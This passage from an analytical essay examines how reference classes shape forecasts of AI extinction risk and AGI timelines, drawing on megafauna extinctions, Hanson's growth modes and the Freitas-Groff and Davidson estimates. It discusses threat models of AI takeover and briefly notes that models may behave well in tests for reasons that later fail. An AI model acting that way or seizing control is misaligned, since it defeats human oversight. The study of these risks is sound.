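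In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that for this reason people who rely on the historical record systematically underestimate how often catastrophes of this kind occur. They had asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes in mind, but the reasoning also applies to inventions. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that the missing cases create a bias like the one that comes from studying only survivors. His view seems plausible because the safe example has more than eight times as many surviving planets as the dangerous one, so if our own survival is evidence, it favours the lower risk by about eight to one.

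We can judge taw's argument without settling whether survival counts as ordinary evidence. If it does, ten harmless outcomes make a 20% risk per invention look unlikely, but a 5% risk would still leave a 60% chance of getting through all ten. So even on the view that helps taw more, the record doesn't bring the probability close to zero.

Smaller catastrophes avoid the problem because they leave survivors who can record them, as a plague that kills a third of Europe does. The records of plagues, wars and famines can therefore be roughly complete. They include plenty of mass death, some of which people saw coming. They also provide evidence for the sceptics, since no invention has yet killed even a tenth of humanity, and we would know if one had. That should reassure us about dangers that usually do moderate damage and only occasionally do extreme damage, but less so about an AI system that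 would either fail to take control or succeed completely.

### Other predictions to compare

Predictions about new technology include experts' claims that something couldn't be done, as well as warnings of doom. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A Boeing engineer is supposed to have said that nobody would ever build a plane bigger than the company's 247, which carried ten people. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI was impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain statement about itself, though people could. Dale Jacquette also argued in 1987 that AI was impossible.

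If warnings about AI belong with failed prophecies, doubts about AI could belong with experts' mistaken claims that something was impossible. But a list of those mistakes has the same fault as the list of panics, because it leaves out the cases where the experts were right, such as when they said that perpetual motion was impossible. Alexander admits that he liked the Rutherford story until he noticed that it worked just like the coffee argument.

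The people who build a technology sometimes warn about it. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, cautioned in 1945 that people who took too little of it would breed resistant bacteria, and resistant infections now kill more than a million people a year. John von Neumann, who helped develop the atomic bomb, was less accurate. In a 1955 essay quoted in Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, he wrote that the globe would be "dangerously small" for the explosive power available by 1980, but 1980 passed without a nuclear war. Szilard warned in 1950 of bombs that would coat the Earth in radioactive cobalt, but no country built one.

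Developers know more than outsiders about what their technology can do, though they may also have reasons to exaggerate. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that the second consideration outweighs the first for AI, and that working in the industry makes people less reliable as commentators. Recht makes a different point, which fits poorly with his own comparison to a cult. He describes scenarios such as *AI 2027* as "design documents, not forecasts", because they record what companies with trillions of dollars are trying to build. Medieval prophets had no such resources for bringing about the last days. If Recht is right about the companies, the failures of earlier prophets are weak evidence about whether this prediction will come true.

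Finally, people ignored many warnings that were right. In 1898, British factory inspectors reported that asbestos dust was harmful, but Britain did not ban asbestos completely until 1999. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* puts the deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, in the hundreds of thousands. Doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, and the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* has a chapter on the case. The agency's editors were looking for ignored warnings, so their collection is no more representative than Pessimists Archive's.

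### How predictions about AI have done

A narrower class contains only predictions about when AI will match human abilities. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, analysed 95 of them from 1950 onwards. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more. About a third fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction, which is soon enough to seem important but too far away to be checked soon. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their waiting times looked much the same as the rest. The analysis found little support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

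Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave indistinguishable predictions. This often-repeated finding came from a spreadsheet error, which Grace identified in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016). The column that supposedly identified experts actually recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so several people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Armstrong's new figures, in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, show clear differences. Among researchers working specifically on human-level AI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers.

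The famous early failures also come from an unusual group of people. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the same collection, people who volunteer predictions in public give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys. The collection has only six predictions from before 1980, all of them unusually early. Donald Michie's survey from the early 1970s is rarely quoted, but it covered about ten times as many computer scientists, most of whom correctly expected that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

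Since then, several milestones have come sooner than people expected. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, guessed that a computer was about ten years from beating a top professional on equal terms. DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in 2016. Forecasters in 2021 expected AI to score about 52% on a set of competition mathematics problems by 2025, but by then it scored 97% on a sample of them. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by 2000 a computer would fool about 30% of judges in a short conversation. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later predicted that a computer would pass Turing's test in 2029. Language models were passing five-minute versions by 2025, 25 years after Turing's date and four years before Kurzweil's, though Kurzweil had a harder test in mind.

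Armstrong and Sotala thought people can forecast steady work reasonably well but can hardly forecast insights at all. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, whose age suggested it would not be settled soon. They added that with AI, forecasters don't even know which insights are missing.

### From bad prophets to a probability

Confident predictions of dates for AI have been both too early and too late, sometimes by decades. That is a good reason to distrust the next one, including a confident claim that nothing important will happen before 2050.

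Even if warnings about AI are unreliable, it doesn't follow that the world is safe. Landau-Taylor argues that the public appetite for stories of technological apocalypse far exceeds the supply of real ones, so such stories spread whether or not they are true. If he is right, the warnings are like a smoke alarm that goes off whenever somebody makes toast. It is sensible to ignore the alarm, but the chance of a fire is the same as it was before the alarm went off, and an owner whose kitchen has faulty wiring should still worry about that. Landau-Taylor also says that each prediction of doom should be judged on its technical merits.

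Many current warnings are also stated as probabilities, which makes them difficult to count as failures. Mueller mentions a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade, and jokes that if we are all still here, the alarmists can declare themselves 90% right. The joke is fair in that a decade without a catastrophe could not refute the forecast, but for the same reason the forecast could not be counted as a failure. If ten unrelated warnings had each correctly described a 10% risk, there would be a 35% chance that none of the disasters happened, and the record would then look just like the one taw described.

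## What follows if AI is counted among new species or jumps in economic growth?

People who expect AI to change the world drastically often prefer to treat it as a new and more capable species, or as the next in a short series of jumps in economic growth. The species comparison is mostly about who ends up in control, while the growth comparison is about how fast things could change.

The argument from species starts with gorillas, which are far stronger than people but depend on human decisions for their survival. People gained this power by planning, working together and making tools, all of which take intelligence. If something more intelligent than us appeared, it might gain the same kind of power over us. What happened to other species as humans spread around the world provides evidence beyond this analogy.

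### Which animals died out

The largest animals did worst. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived to the year 1000. Australia lost nearly all its large animals and the Americas lost a great many, while Africa's losses were moderate. Very few small animals or plants went extinct.

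| Class | What happened as modern humans spread |
|---|---|
| Plant-eating land mammals of a tonne or more | 46 of 57 species died out (81%) |
| Mammals of 1 to 9 kg | Very few species died out |
| All animals and plants | A very small share of species died out |
| Other great apes | Several kinds of orangutan died out; the surviving species are all endangered |
| Other human species | All died out, though perhaps not because of us |

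People can quote the top row for a frightening number or the third for a reassuring one. (A later section covers the probabilities that people have calculated from such figures.) To choose between them, we would need to know which of these animals people most resemble. By weight we belong with the large ones, since palaeontologists usually set the threshold for "megafauna" at 45 kg, and we also breed slowly, as large animals do. But we are more like rats in numbers and range, since there are more than eight billion of us and large animals tend to live at low densities.

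Body size is the best predictor of extinction in the record, probably because large animals such as mammoths gave hunters more meat and could not replace their losses quickly. An AI system would have no use for meat, so we may learn little about AI from this predictor.

The 81% is also weaker evidence than it looks. It describes 57 species, but they all met the same newcomer, so it gives us only one case of how a newcomer of superior intelligence treats others.

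Researchers have argued for two centuries about whether people or the climate killed these animals. Svenning and colleagues find little support for climate as the cause. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) tested the question on 139 surviving large species, using the traces that past population sizes leave in an animal's genome. A climate model fitted to populations from 742,000 to 100,000 years ago predicted later populations well at first but missed the collapse of the last 50,000 years. Models that used the date of human arrival did better. The two teams overlap, so their findings are not fully independent, but the evidence that humans were responsible is strong.

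Bergman and colleagues also found that 91% of the surviving species had declined, and estimated that the total number of large wild animals fell by 92–95% over those 50,000 years, so the fact that a species survived is not very reassuring. Some species have recovered recently. Europe's wolves have increased by more than 1,800% since the 1960s, and its bison by more than 16,000%, which Svenning and colleagues attribute to people becoming more tolerant of them. The record therefore supports the claim that weaker species come to depend on the stronger one much better than it supports any particular probability of extinction.

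### Our closest relatives

The other human species may be the best guide, because they competed with us for the same food and land. All of them have disappeared, so the rate is 100% if we count every disappearance, but nobody knows what share of them *Homo sapiens* drove to extinction.

The Neanderthals, who vanished about 40,000 years ago, are the best-studied case. In *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021) asked 216 researchers to rate possible causes of their extinction from 0 to 6. Demographic causes, such as small populations and inbreeding, averaged 3.41. Environmental causes averaged 3.08, and competition with modern humans was lowest at 2.40.

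The ranking depends on how the survey grouped the causes, so it doesn't establish that most experts think modern humans weren't to blame. The competition score is an average of five supposed advantages of modern humans. One of these is better bodies, which few respondents believed in, and it lowers the average. Social advantages alone scored 3.19, almost the same as climate. The survey also counted epidemics as environmental, although one of the main theories is that modern humans brought the diseases with them.

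Other studies leave several explanations open. According to *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (2019), Neanderthal populations were so small that they might have died out even without competition from us. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* (2024) reports that the changing climate shrank their habitat, but also that they had survived similar lows before, which makes *Homo sapiens* a more likely cause. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) shows that small, repeated waves of immigration and interbreeding could have absorbed the Neanderthals over 10,000 to 30,000 years without either species having any advantage. This last explanation has no obvious counterpart with AI, because humans and software can't interbreed.

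Vaesen and colleagues also tested whether these opinions were politically motivated. Some archaeologists had accused those who saw Neanderthals as inferior of clinging to Victorian ideas about progress, and their opponents had blamed the opposite view on modern social-justice politics. The survey therefore measured respondents' agreeableness and their attitudes to social hierarchy and to animals. None of these predicted what respondents thought had happened to the Neanderthals, so the survey supported neither accusation, though both had sounded plausible.

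### Mammoths did not build us

The obvious objection to comparing AI to a new species is that people make AI. Mammoths had no say in what humans would be like, whereas AI companies choose what to train their models on, test them and can withdraw the ones that misbehave. Natural selection also favours whatever leaves the most descendants, so it tends to produce creatures that fight over food and territory. Engineers have no reason to want AI to behave that way. On this view, AI is less like a rival species than like dogs, which people bred and which have not displaced them.

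There are two decent replies. The first is that engineers train a model and keep what performs well rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Like breeders, they are selecting among things they only partly understand, and a model that behaves well in tests may do so for reasons that won't hold later. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk bear on this point. The second is that people could breed dogs safely because dogs never became cleverer than their breeders, and the history of domestication covers only cases where the breeder stayed in charge.

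The comparison doesn't require AI to be hostile, either. People who hunted mammoths wanted food and probably had no wish to exterminate them. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is more optimistic. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he points out that nobody expects short people to murder tall people in their sleep, because they trade with and marry one another. He argues that wars happen between groups that live apart, so robots that were part of our economy would be unlikely to wipe us out.

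Horses were part of our economy too. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and lorries had replaced them. Hanson expects wages to collapse if machines can do every job, but he thinks people could live comfortably on the property and businesses they own. Horses owned nothing, so his optimism depends on people keeping their property rights when machines do all the work. We can't learn from the history of other species whether they would.

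### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson himself compares AI to economic revolutions. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he began with Brad DeLong's estimates of world output. There are no direct figures for most of history, so DeLong derived them from population, reasoning that most people lived close to subsistence. Hanson described the record as a few "growth modes". In each mode, output doubles at a regular interval until a faster mode takes over. He added the growth of the largest animal brains as an earlier mode.

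The table gives the doubling times people usually quote. The last column applies each past speed-up to an economy that doubles every 15 years, or about 783 weeks.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time if that speed-up recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | – |
| Hunters | 230,000 years | about 150 times | 5 weeks |
| Farmers | 860 years | about 270 times | 3 weeks |
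| Industry | 15 years | about 57 times | 14 weeks |

The next growth mode would therefore double the economy every 3 to 14 weeks. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* lists the same doubling times for past modes but gives Hanson's forecast as one to two weeks.

The explanation is that Hanson fitted two models, and people quote the doubling times from one and the forecast from the other. The doubling times come from a model that simply adds the modes together. To fit the data, it needs an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, which Hanson found hard to interpret. He preferred a model that combines an old mode x with a new mode y like this:

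output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. When a is large, the faster mode takes over almost at once, and when a is close to 0, the changeover takes a very long time. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and only 0.094 for the arrival of industry. According to this model, the industrial revolution was only about half finished in 2000. The 15-year doubling time was a blend of older, slower growth and an industrial mode that would double every 6.3 years by itself.

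The forecast starts from 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. The speed-ups also change to about 150, 250 and 140 times, mainly because industry now looks much faster than farming. Dividing 329 weeks by these speed-ups gives Hanson's figures of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

The same mismatch seems to affect his 2008 article. It takes an economy that doubles every 15 years, speeds it up 60 to 250 times, and gets a doubling time of a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by those speedups gives three weeks to three months. Starting from 6.3 years gives one to five and a half weeks, much closer to what he wrote.

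### How much can three ratios support?

Hanson's two models fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%, but their forecasts differ. If we include the awkward 58-year mode, the simple sum predicts a next doubling time of about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message from June 1998, Hanson gave a range of one month to four years. Hanson's forecasts, based on much the same history, have therefore ranged from nine days to four years.

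Some evidence counts against the model Hanson prefers. It implies that the old and new modes would contribute equally by 2020, when the economy should have been doubling every 12 or 13 years, or growing by nearly 6% a year. The world economy grows by about 3% in an ordinary year. Official figures may miss some improvements in the quality of goods, but surely not enough to close that gap. Hanson also ran a test using only data up to 1900 to predict twentieth-century growth. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and his preferred model predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

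Even if the three ratios are correct and the next one comes from the same distribution, there is only a 50% chance that it will fall between the smallest and largest of those three. This is because the last of four draws is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in size. Three numbers can easily be close together by luck, so the closeness of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks doesn't show that the forecast is precise.

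It is also doubtful that there are three ratios. Hanson acknowledges that brain size isn't economic output, and without it there are two ratios and the 50% falls to 33%. In his 2008 article, however, he suggests that the growth of the universe might be a fifth era, which would raise the count. The hunters' doubling time relies heavily on two estimates of population in the very distant past, and in *Testing My Growth Model* Hanson describes the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras as "pretty poor".

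One can also doubt that history divides into modes at all. Some researchers have instead fitted a single curve that rises ever more steeply. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used such a curve to predict that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Hanson's modes avoid this absurdity and fit the record much better than the best curve of that kind, which reached infinity in 2004. But because his list contains only jumps, it can suggest how large another would be but not whether one will come. Hanson's dates for the next transition range from 1963 to 2162, depending on the model and on what he assumed the eras had in common.

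Hanson has generally been more cautious than the people who quote him. In the abstract of his paper's final version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days, and in 2008 he gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

Growth has sped up enormously at least twice, so it could do so again. Even the slowest of Hanson's forecasts, a doubling every four years, means growth of 19% a year. The world economy has never grown that fast, but that doesn't rule it out. A good reason to expect such growth from AI, however, has to come from how AI works. Hanson offers one in the same 2008 article, and it doesn't depend on the ratios. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages, so a machine that could do people's work, and that factories could copy in far less time than it takes to raise a child, would remove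 the economy's main shortage.

### Yudkowsky's class of two

Yudkowsky thinks farming is too small a change to compare with self-improving AI. If he had to choose a reference class for such AI, he would include only the origin of life and the point when human design joined evolution as a way of producing complex things. He concludes that people who expect life to go on much as before will end up "looking pathetically overconservative".

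In Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a collection of their exchanges from 2008 onwards, Yudkowsky explains why the origin of life was such a break. For billions of years, nothing in the universe built on earlier successes. A star that burned unusually long did not pass this quality on to other stars. Then a molecule, or perhaps a cycle of chemicals, began to copy itself imperfectly. Some of the altered copies were better at copying themselves, and further improvements built on those. Nobody could have predicted squirrels by extending the trends of the previous nine billion years. Human design was faster again, because a person can reject a bad idea by thinking about it, while natural selection removes a bad design only as the animals that have it die. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that redesigned itself would be a change of the same order, because it would be improving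 the thing that does the designing.

The choice between these classes also affects how widely we should expect AI's gains to be shared. Hanson notes that our form of life seems to have eliminated all traces of any other on Earth, while farming and industry left far more room for competitors, mainly because know-how spread to others. Many companies and countries will probably share in the gains if AI is like farming or industry, but a single system might take everything if it is like the origin of life. Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky would say more than 10%.

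Hanson and Yudkowsky each use a reference class that suits his estimate, but this doesn't mean either picked it for that reason. Hanson studies economic growth and sees AI as a burst of growth. Yudkowsky thinks about how the search for better designs works and sees AI as a new kind of search. In both cases the theory came first and determined which past events looked similar. Yudkowsky complained that applying the word "singularity" to brains, farming, industry and AI alike "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there". Hanson answered that his categories came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades, while Yudkowsky had worked out his own. That testing is a real advantage, though it was done on economies run by people.

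Yudkowsky's class is even weaker statistical evidence than Hanson's, because it has only two members and yields no rate. He doesn't claim otherwise, and says he would rather reason about causes and accept vague predictions than play "reference class tennis".

His main complaint about the game is that some reference class will always look right in hindsight. If one AI system suddenly races ahead, people will say that AI resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say it resembled the invention of farming. If nothing much happens, they will say it resembled the prophecies in the Book of Daniel. Someone who chose the matching class for a bad reason will get as much credit as someone who chose it for a good one.

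The classes differ in what they lead us to expect beforehand. In Hanson's 2008 article, a transition as gradual as the industrial revolution would have the world economy doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change. Economists would see the early acceleration in the growth figures, and so far they have not. A single system that improved itself inside one company might not affect those figures until very late. The lack of acceleration so far is therefore some evidence against an economic jump in the next year or two, but hardly any against the event Yudkowsky fears.

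## How far does the forecast move when only the class changes?

Changing the reference class can change a forecast about AI by a factor of more than a thousand, even when one person does all the counting. Two attempts to forecast from reference classes show how this happens. One, from 2023, is about the chance that superhuman AI will wipe out humanity, and the other, from 2021, is about when AI will match human abilities. Both authors published their workings, so we can change one choice at a time and see how the answer changes.

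### Five classes, five chances of extinction

Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), collected dozens of past frequencies that could serve as a starting point for the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within 50 years. He sorted them into classes and averaged each class, giving more weight to the frequencies he found more plausible. (The last column of the table uses another kind of average, which is explained below.)

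| Reference class | What he counted | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, more capable species | Share of other species they drove to extinction | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Threatening inventions | Inventions that might have ended humanity, none of which did | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Consumer products | Recalls and dangerous defects in cars, drugs and meat | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| AI systems so far | Deaths in AI incidents, extrapolated to eight billion | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
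| Known threats to humanity | Asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks and others | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |

By the ordinary average, the top row is about 1 in 15 and the bottom row about 1 in 19,000, so the highest is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Multiplied by eight billion people, that is the difference between 535 million expected deaths and about 430,000. (The 6.69% comes from his summary. A later part of the same document has 8.24% for what seems to be the same quantity.)

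Some of these rows are much weaker than others. The products row includes the share of car models that manufacturers recall within 50 years, 58.5%, but most car recalls involve no deaths. For the AI row, Freitas-Groff had at most a few dozen incidents in which an AI system killed someone. He fitted several statistical curves to the death tolls and used them to estimate the chance of a toll of eight billion, roughly everyone alive. None of the curves passed a test of fit, and he describes the attempt as trying to "fit a square peg into a round hole". But dropping both rows doesn't narrow the range, because the highest and lowest numbers come from the other classes.

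Each of those extremes has some merit. People say AI could kill everyone, so it seems natural to compare it with asteroids and plagues. However, asteroids don't pursue survivors, and he expects this class to understate the danger from a system that pursues goals. New species do pursue goals, though nobody designed them, as the previous section discussed. He gives the species class the most weight and known threats the next most, and his weighted average over all the classes is 3.75%.

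The forecast also depends on the outcome chosen. When he asked what share of humanity's resources superhuman AI would control, the overall averages were 16% and 26%. For this question he could include governments and corporations, which he treats as minds more capable than any individual and which already control a great deal.

### One wave of extinctions, six base rates

Estimates within the species class differ almost as much as estimates from different classes. Freitas-Groff starts from an estimate that half of all megafauna species died out soon after humans arrived. (The 81% in the previous section covers only plant-eaters of a tonne or more.) But other great apes are also cleverer than most of the species around them, and as far as he knows they have driven nothing to extinction. If there are eight species of great ape and only one did any damage, the average damage per species is an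 eighth as large. He makes the same adjustment for all 450 primate species, and again for genera, which are groups of closely related species.

| Who counts as a more intelligent newcomer | Share of megafauna species lost | Share of megafauna genera lost |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% | 67% |
| The average great ape | 6.25% | 16.8% |
| The average primate | 0.11% | 0.93% |

All six numbers are based on the same extinctions of mammoths and ground sloths, yet the highest is about 600 times the lowest. Someone who wants a low number can say that humans are an outlier among primates, but an opponent who wants a high one can reply that AI more capable than any human would be an outlier too.

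The reply is good, because the worry is about an AI that outclasses us by more than a lemur outclasses a mouse. But it needs an argument about how large the gap in ability would have to be. In a passage that Freitas-Groff quotes, Joe Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet never controlled the fate of mice.

### Eighty-one inventions or seven?

No invention has wiped out humanity, so the plain base rate for inventions is zero, which can't be the right forecast. Freitas-Groff deals with this by adding imaginary cases to the record. Before counting anything, he assumes half an extinction and half a survival, which statisticians call a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate for the next one is

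chance = 0.5 / (n + 1)

The numerator is always one half, so the result depends only on n. He estimated n in three ways. First, he went through a list of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could imagine a story ending in something like extinction. Second, he grouped these inventions into fairly distinct categories. Third, he estimated what share of today's emerging technologies come with a plausible claim of extinction risk, and applied that share to the past. His results imply the counts below.

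| What counts as one case | n | Estimated chance of extinction | Risk per case that would make the clean record a 1% fluke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each threatening invention | 81 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Each category of threatening invention | 9 | 5% | 40% |
| Each invention, by the share that seems threatening today | about 7 | 6.3% | 49% |

The estimates differ tenfold although everybody agrees about what happened. The last column shows that if there were only seven real tests, humanity could have faced nearly a 50% chance of failing each one and still had a 1% chance of passing them all.

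The formula treats every case as a separate test, but the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile may not be three separate tests. If the world survived all three for the same reason, such as each side's fear of retaliation, we learn little from the second and third survivals that we didn't learn from the first. Counting many closely related inventions separately therefore makes the record look more reassuring than it is. Merging them into a few categories understates the record, because each new weapon did bring some new ways for things to go wrong. Nobody knows the best count, which lies somewhere in between.

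If we assume one imaginary extinction and one imaginary survival instead of half of each, the estimate from nine categories rises from 5% to 9%. Freitas-Groff thinks the estimates from inventions are probably too high, because they start from even odds and ignore the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have already survived.

### Which kind of average?

To take the geometric mean of two numbers, we multiply them and take the square root. For 10% and 0.001%, the ordinary average is about 5% and the geometric mean is about 0.1%. The ordinary average depends mostly on the highest numbers in a list, while a single tiny number can pull the geometric mean down a long way. (Freitas-Groff applies it to odds instead of probabilities, which makes little difference when the chances are small.)

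This choice reduces the species figure from 6.69% to 0.524%, which is below the figure for inventions. It also reduces the average over all the classes from 3.75% to 0.0322%. So two people who accept every class and every weight could still disagree about whether the risk is 1 in 27 or 1 in 3,100.

Very small numbers pull the geometric mean down sharply, and a single zero would make it zero, so he replaced each zero with the next smallest value. His ordinary average for AI systems still includes the zeros, which is why it is lower than the geometric mean in that row. In the products class, the smallest value is a chance of about 1 in 5 billion that recalled meat kills someone. He got it by multiplying the share of American meat that companies recall by one in a million, a US government benchmark for acceptable cancer risk. That number has almost nothing to do with AI, but it helps bring the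 class down from 2.29% to 0.0645%.

The ordinary average seems the better choice. If there is an even chance that the right class is one with a 10% risk, the overall risk is at least 5%, however small the risk in the other class. The geometric mean makes more sense for combining several people's estimates of the same quantity, which is the use recommended in an article he cites, but reference classes are more like rival theories than repeated measurements. The ordinary average also has a weakness, since anyone can raise it by adding one frightening class to the list.

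The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, awarded the essay a second prize of $37,500 in its AI Worldviews Contest. Freitas-Groff concludes that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large", but he sees some value in the exercise. In his view, only the share of megafauna that humans wiped out supports an extinction risk in the middle or upper double digits, so anyone who starts from a number that high has to defend that comparison.

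### Imaginary failures and the date of AGI

Forecasts of when AI will arrive raise similar problems. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began in earnest at a conference at Dartmouth College, and asked what they should expect if they learned each year how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet.

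Pierre-Simon Laplace asked a similar question: how likely is the sun to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of N days? His answer, the rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives (N + 1)/(N + 2). By the end of 2020, AI research had gone 64 years without producing AGI. With the two imaginary years added, the chance of success is 1/66 in the next year and about 20% by the end of 2036.

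Applied from the beginning, though, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Big research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. Davidson therefore kept the one imaginary success and added more imaginary failures. With 299 of them, the chance of success in the first year is 1/300. He calls this the first-trial probability, f. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(1/f + n). To get the chance over several years, we multiply together the yearly chances of failure and subtract the result from one. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

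chance of success within m more years = m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

With n = 64 and m = 16, an f of 1/300 gives 16/379, or 4.2%, which matches his report. The same calculation also gives his figures of 8.9% for 1/100 and 1.5% for 1/1,000.

He drew the imaginary failures from reference classes. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to what he drew from each class.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
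|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | At least 0.5%; 4%; 12% |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were working on in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly below 1/300 | Below 9%, or below 4% |
| Past technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6% |
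| None (Laplace's rule) | 1/2 | 20% |

Davidson considered the top row the most relevant. It draws on 11 successful projects with a median duration of 75 years. The list leaves out failed projects, which he tried to allow for in the cautious figure. The second row is a check on optimism. If scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and each has a high yearly chance of success, several should arrive every decade, which he found hard to believe. The third row assumes that only two past developments changed the world enough to count.

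Mathematical conjectures are the class with the best data, which AI Impacts collected, but he thought they resembled AGI least. AI has since begun to settle conjectures, including the local smoothing conjecture, so the old rate of resolution may no longer hold even for mathematics.

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the report, stresses that the choice of classes makes a big difference to the result. (It misstates the first-trial probability, which is 1/300, as 4%, which is the resulting forecast.) But the table suggests that how one reads a class can matter even more. The forecasts in the top row alone range from 0.5% to 12%, a wider spread than between the rows based on a class. No class yields 1/1,000, the bottom of Davidson's preferred range, which he chose by judgement after considering all four.

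His reviewers proposed other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold and flying to the moon. That class would presumably give a much lower chance, even though people have flown to the moon.

After 64 years of failure, the formula cannot give more than a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, even for someone who had been certain that the first year would succeed. The failures set no corresponding lower limit. For someone who started at 1/1,000, they reduce the chance of success over 16 years only from 1.6% to 1.5%. So when a person using this method says that AGI is very unlikely because researchers have tried for decades and failed, nearly all of the pessimism comes from the choice of class rather than from the failures.

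### Years, researchers or computing power?

The forecast also depends on the unit of time. Laplace's rule gives a 91% chance of AGI in the first decade of research if we count in years, 99% if we count in months, and 83% if we count in two-year periods. Davidson avoids this problem by choosing a probability of success over a longer period, such as 10% in 20 years, and then setting f to match. Counting in months instead of years then makes almost no difference.

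His solution leaves open whether to count attempts by time. Perhaps progress depends on the amount of research, and each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers is one attempt. Or perhaps it depends on computing power, and each 1% increase in the computation behind the largest AI system is one attempt. Both were growing quickly, so counting either gives many more attempts before 2036 than counting years does. His central estimate is 4% if he counts years, 8% if he counts research and 15% if he counts computation.

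The forecast also depends on when people started trying. For an f of 1/100, the chance by 2036 is 9% if we start counting in 1956 and 12% if we start in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. One could also argue that people have wanted to automate their work since society began. Starting in 5000 BC for that reason gives 0.2%. Davidson objects that this treats an ancient year as equal to a modern one. When he gave earlier years less weight because progress was slower, the chance rose to between 4% and 5%.

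He combined these approaches and set aside some probability that AGI is impossible. His overall estimate for 2036 was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

### What the formula missed after 2020

Nobody has yet built AGI as Davidson defined it. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, notes that models still struggle with complex, real-world tasks. Davidson calculated in advance that if AGI did not arrive by 2025, his estimate for 2036 should fall from 8% to 4.6%. Under the simple formula with an f of 1/300, the estimate will fall from 4.2% to 2.6% by the end of 2026.

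Until AGI arrives, his formula can only lower the chance for a fixed date, because he deliberately left out what AI systems can do. People who do consider AI capabilities have revised their forecasts in both directions. According to FutureSearch, which tracks AGI forecasts, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their expected dates later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026 because of rapid progress at Anthropic.

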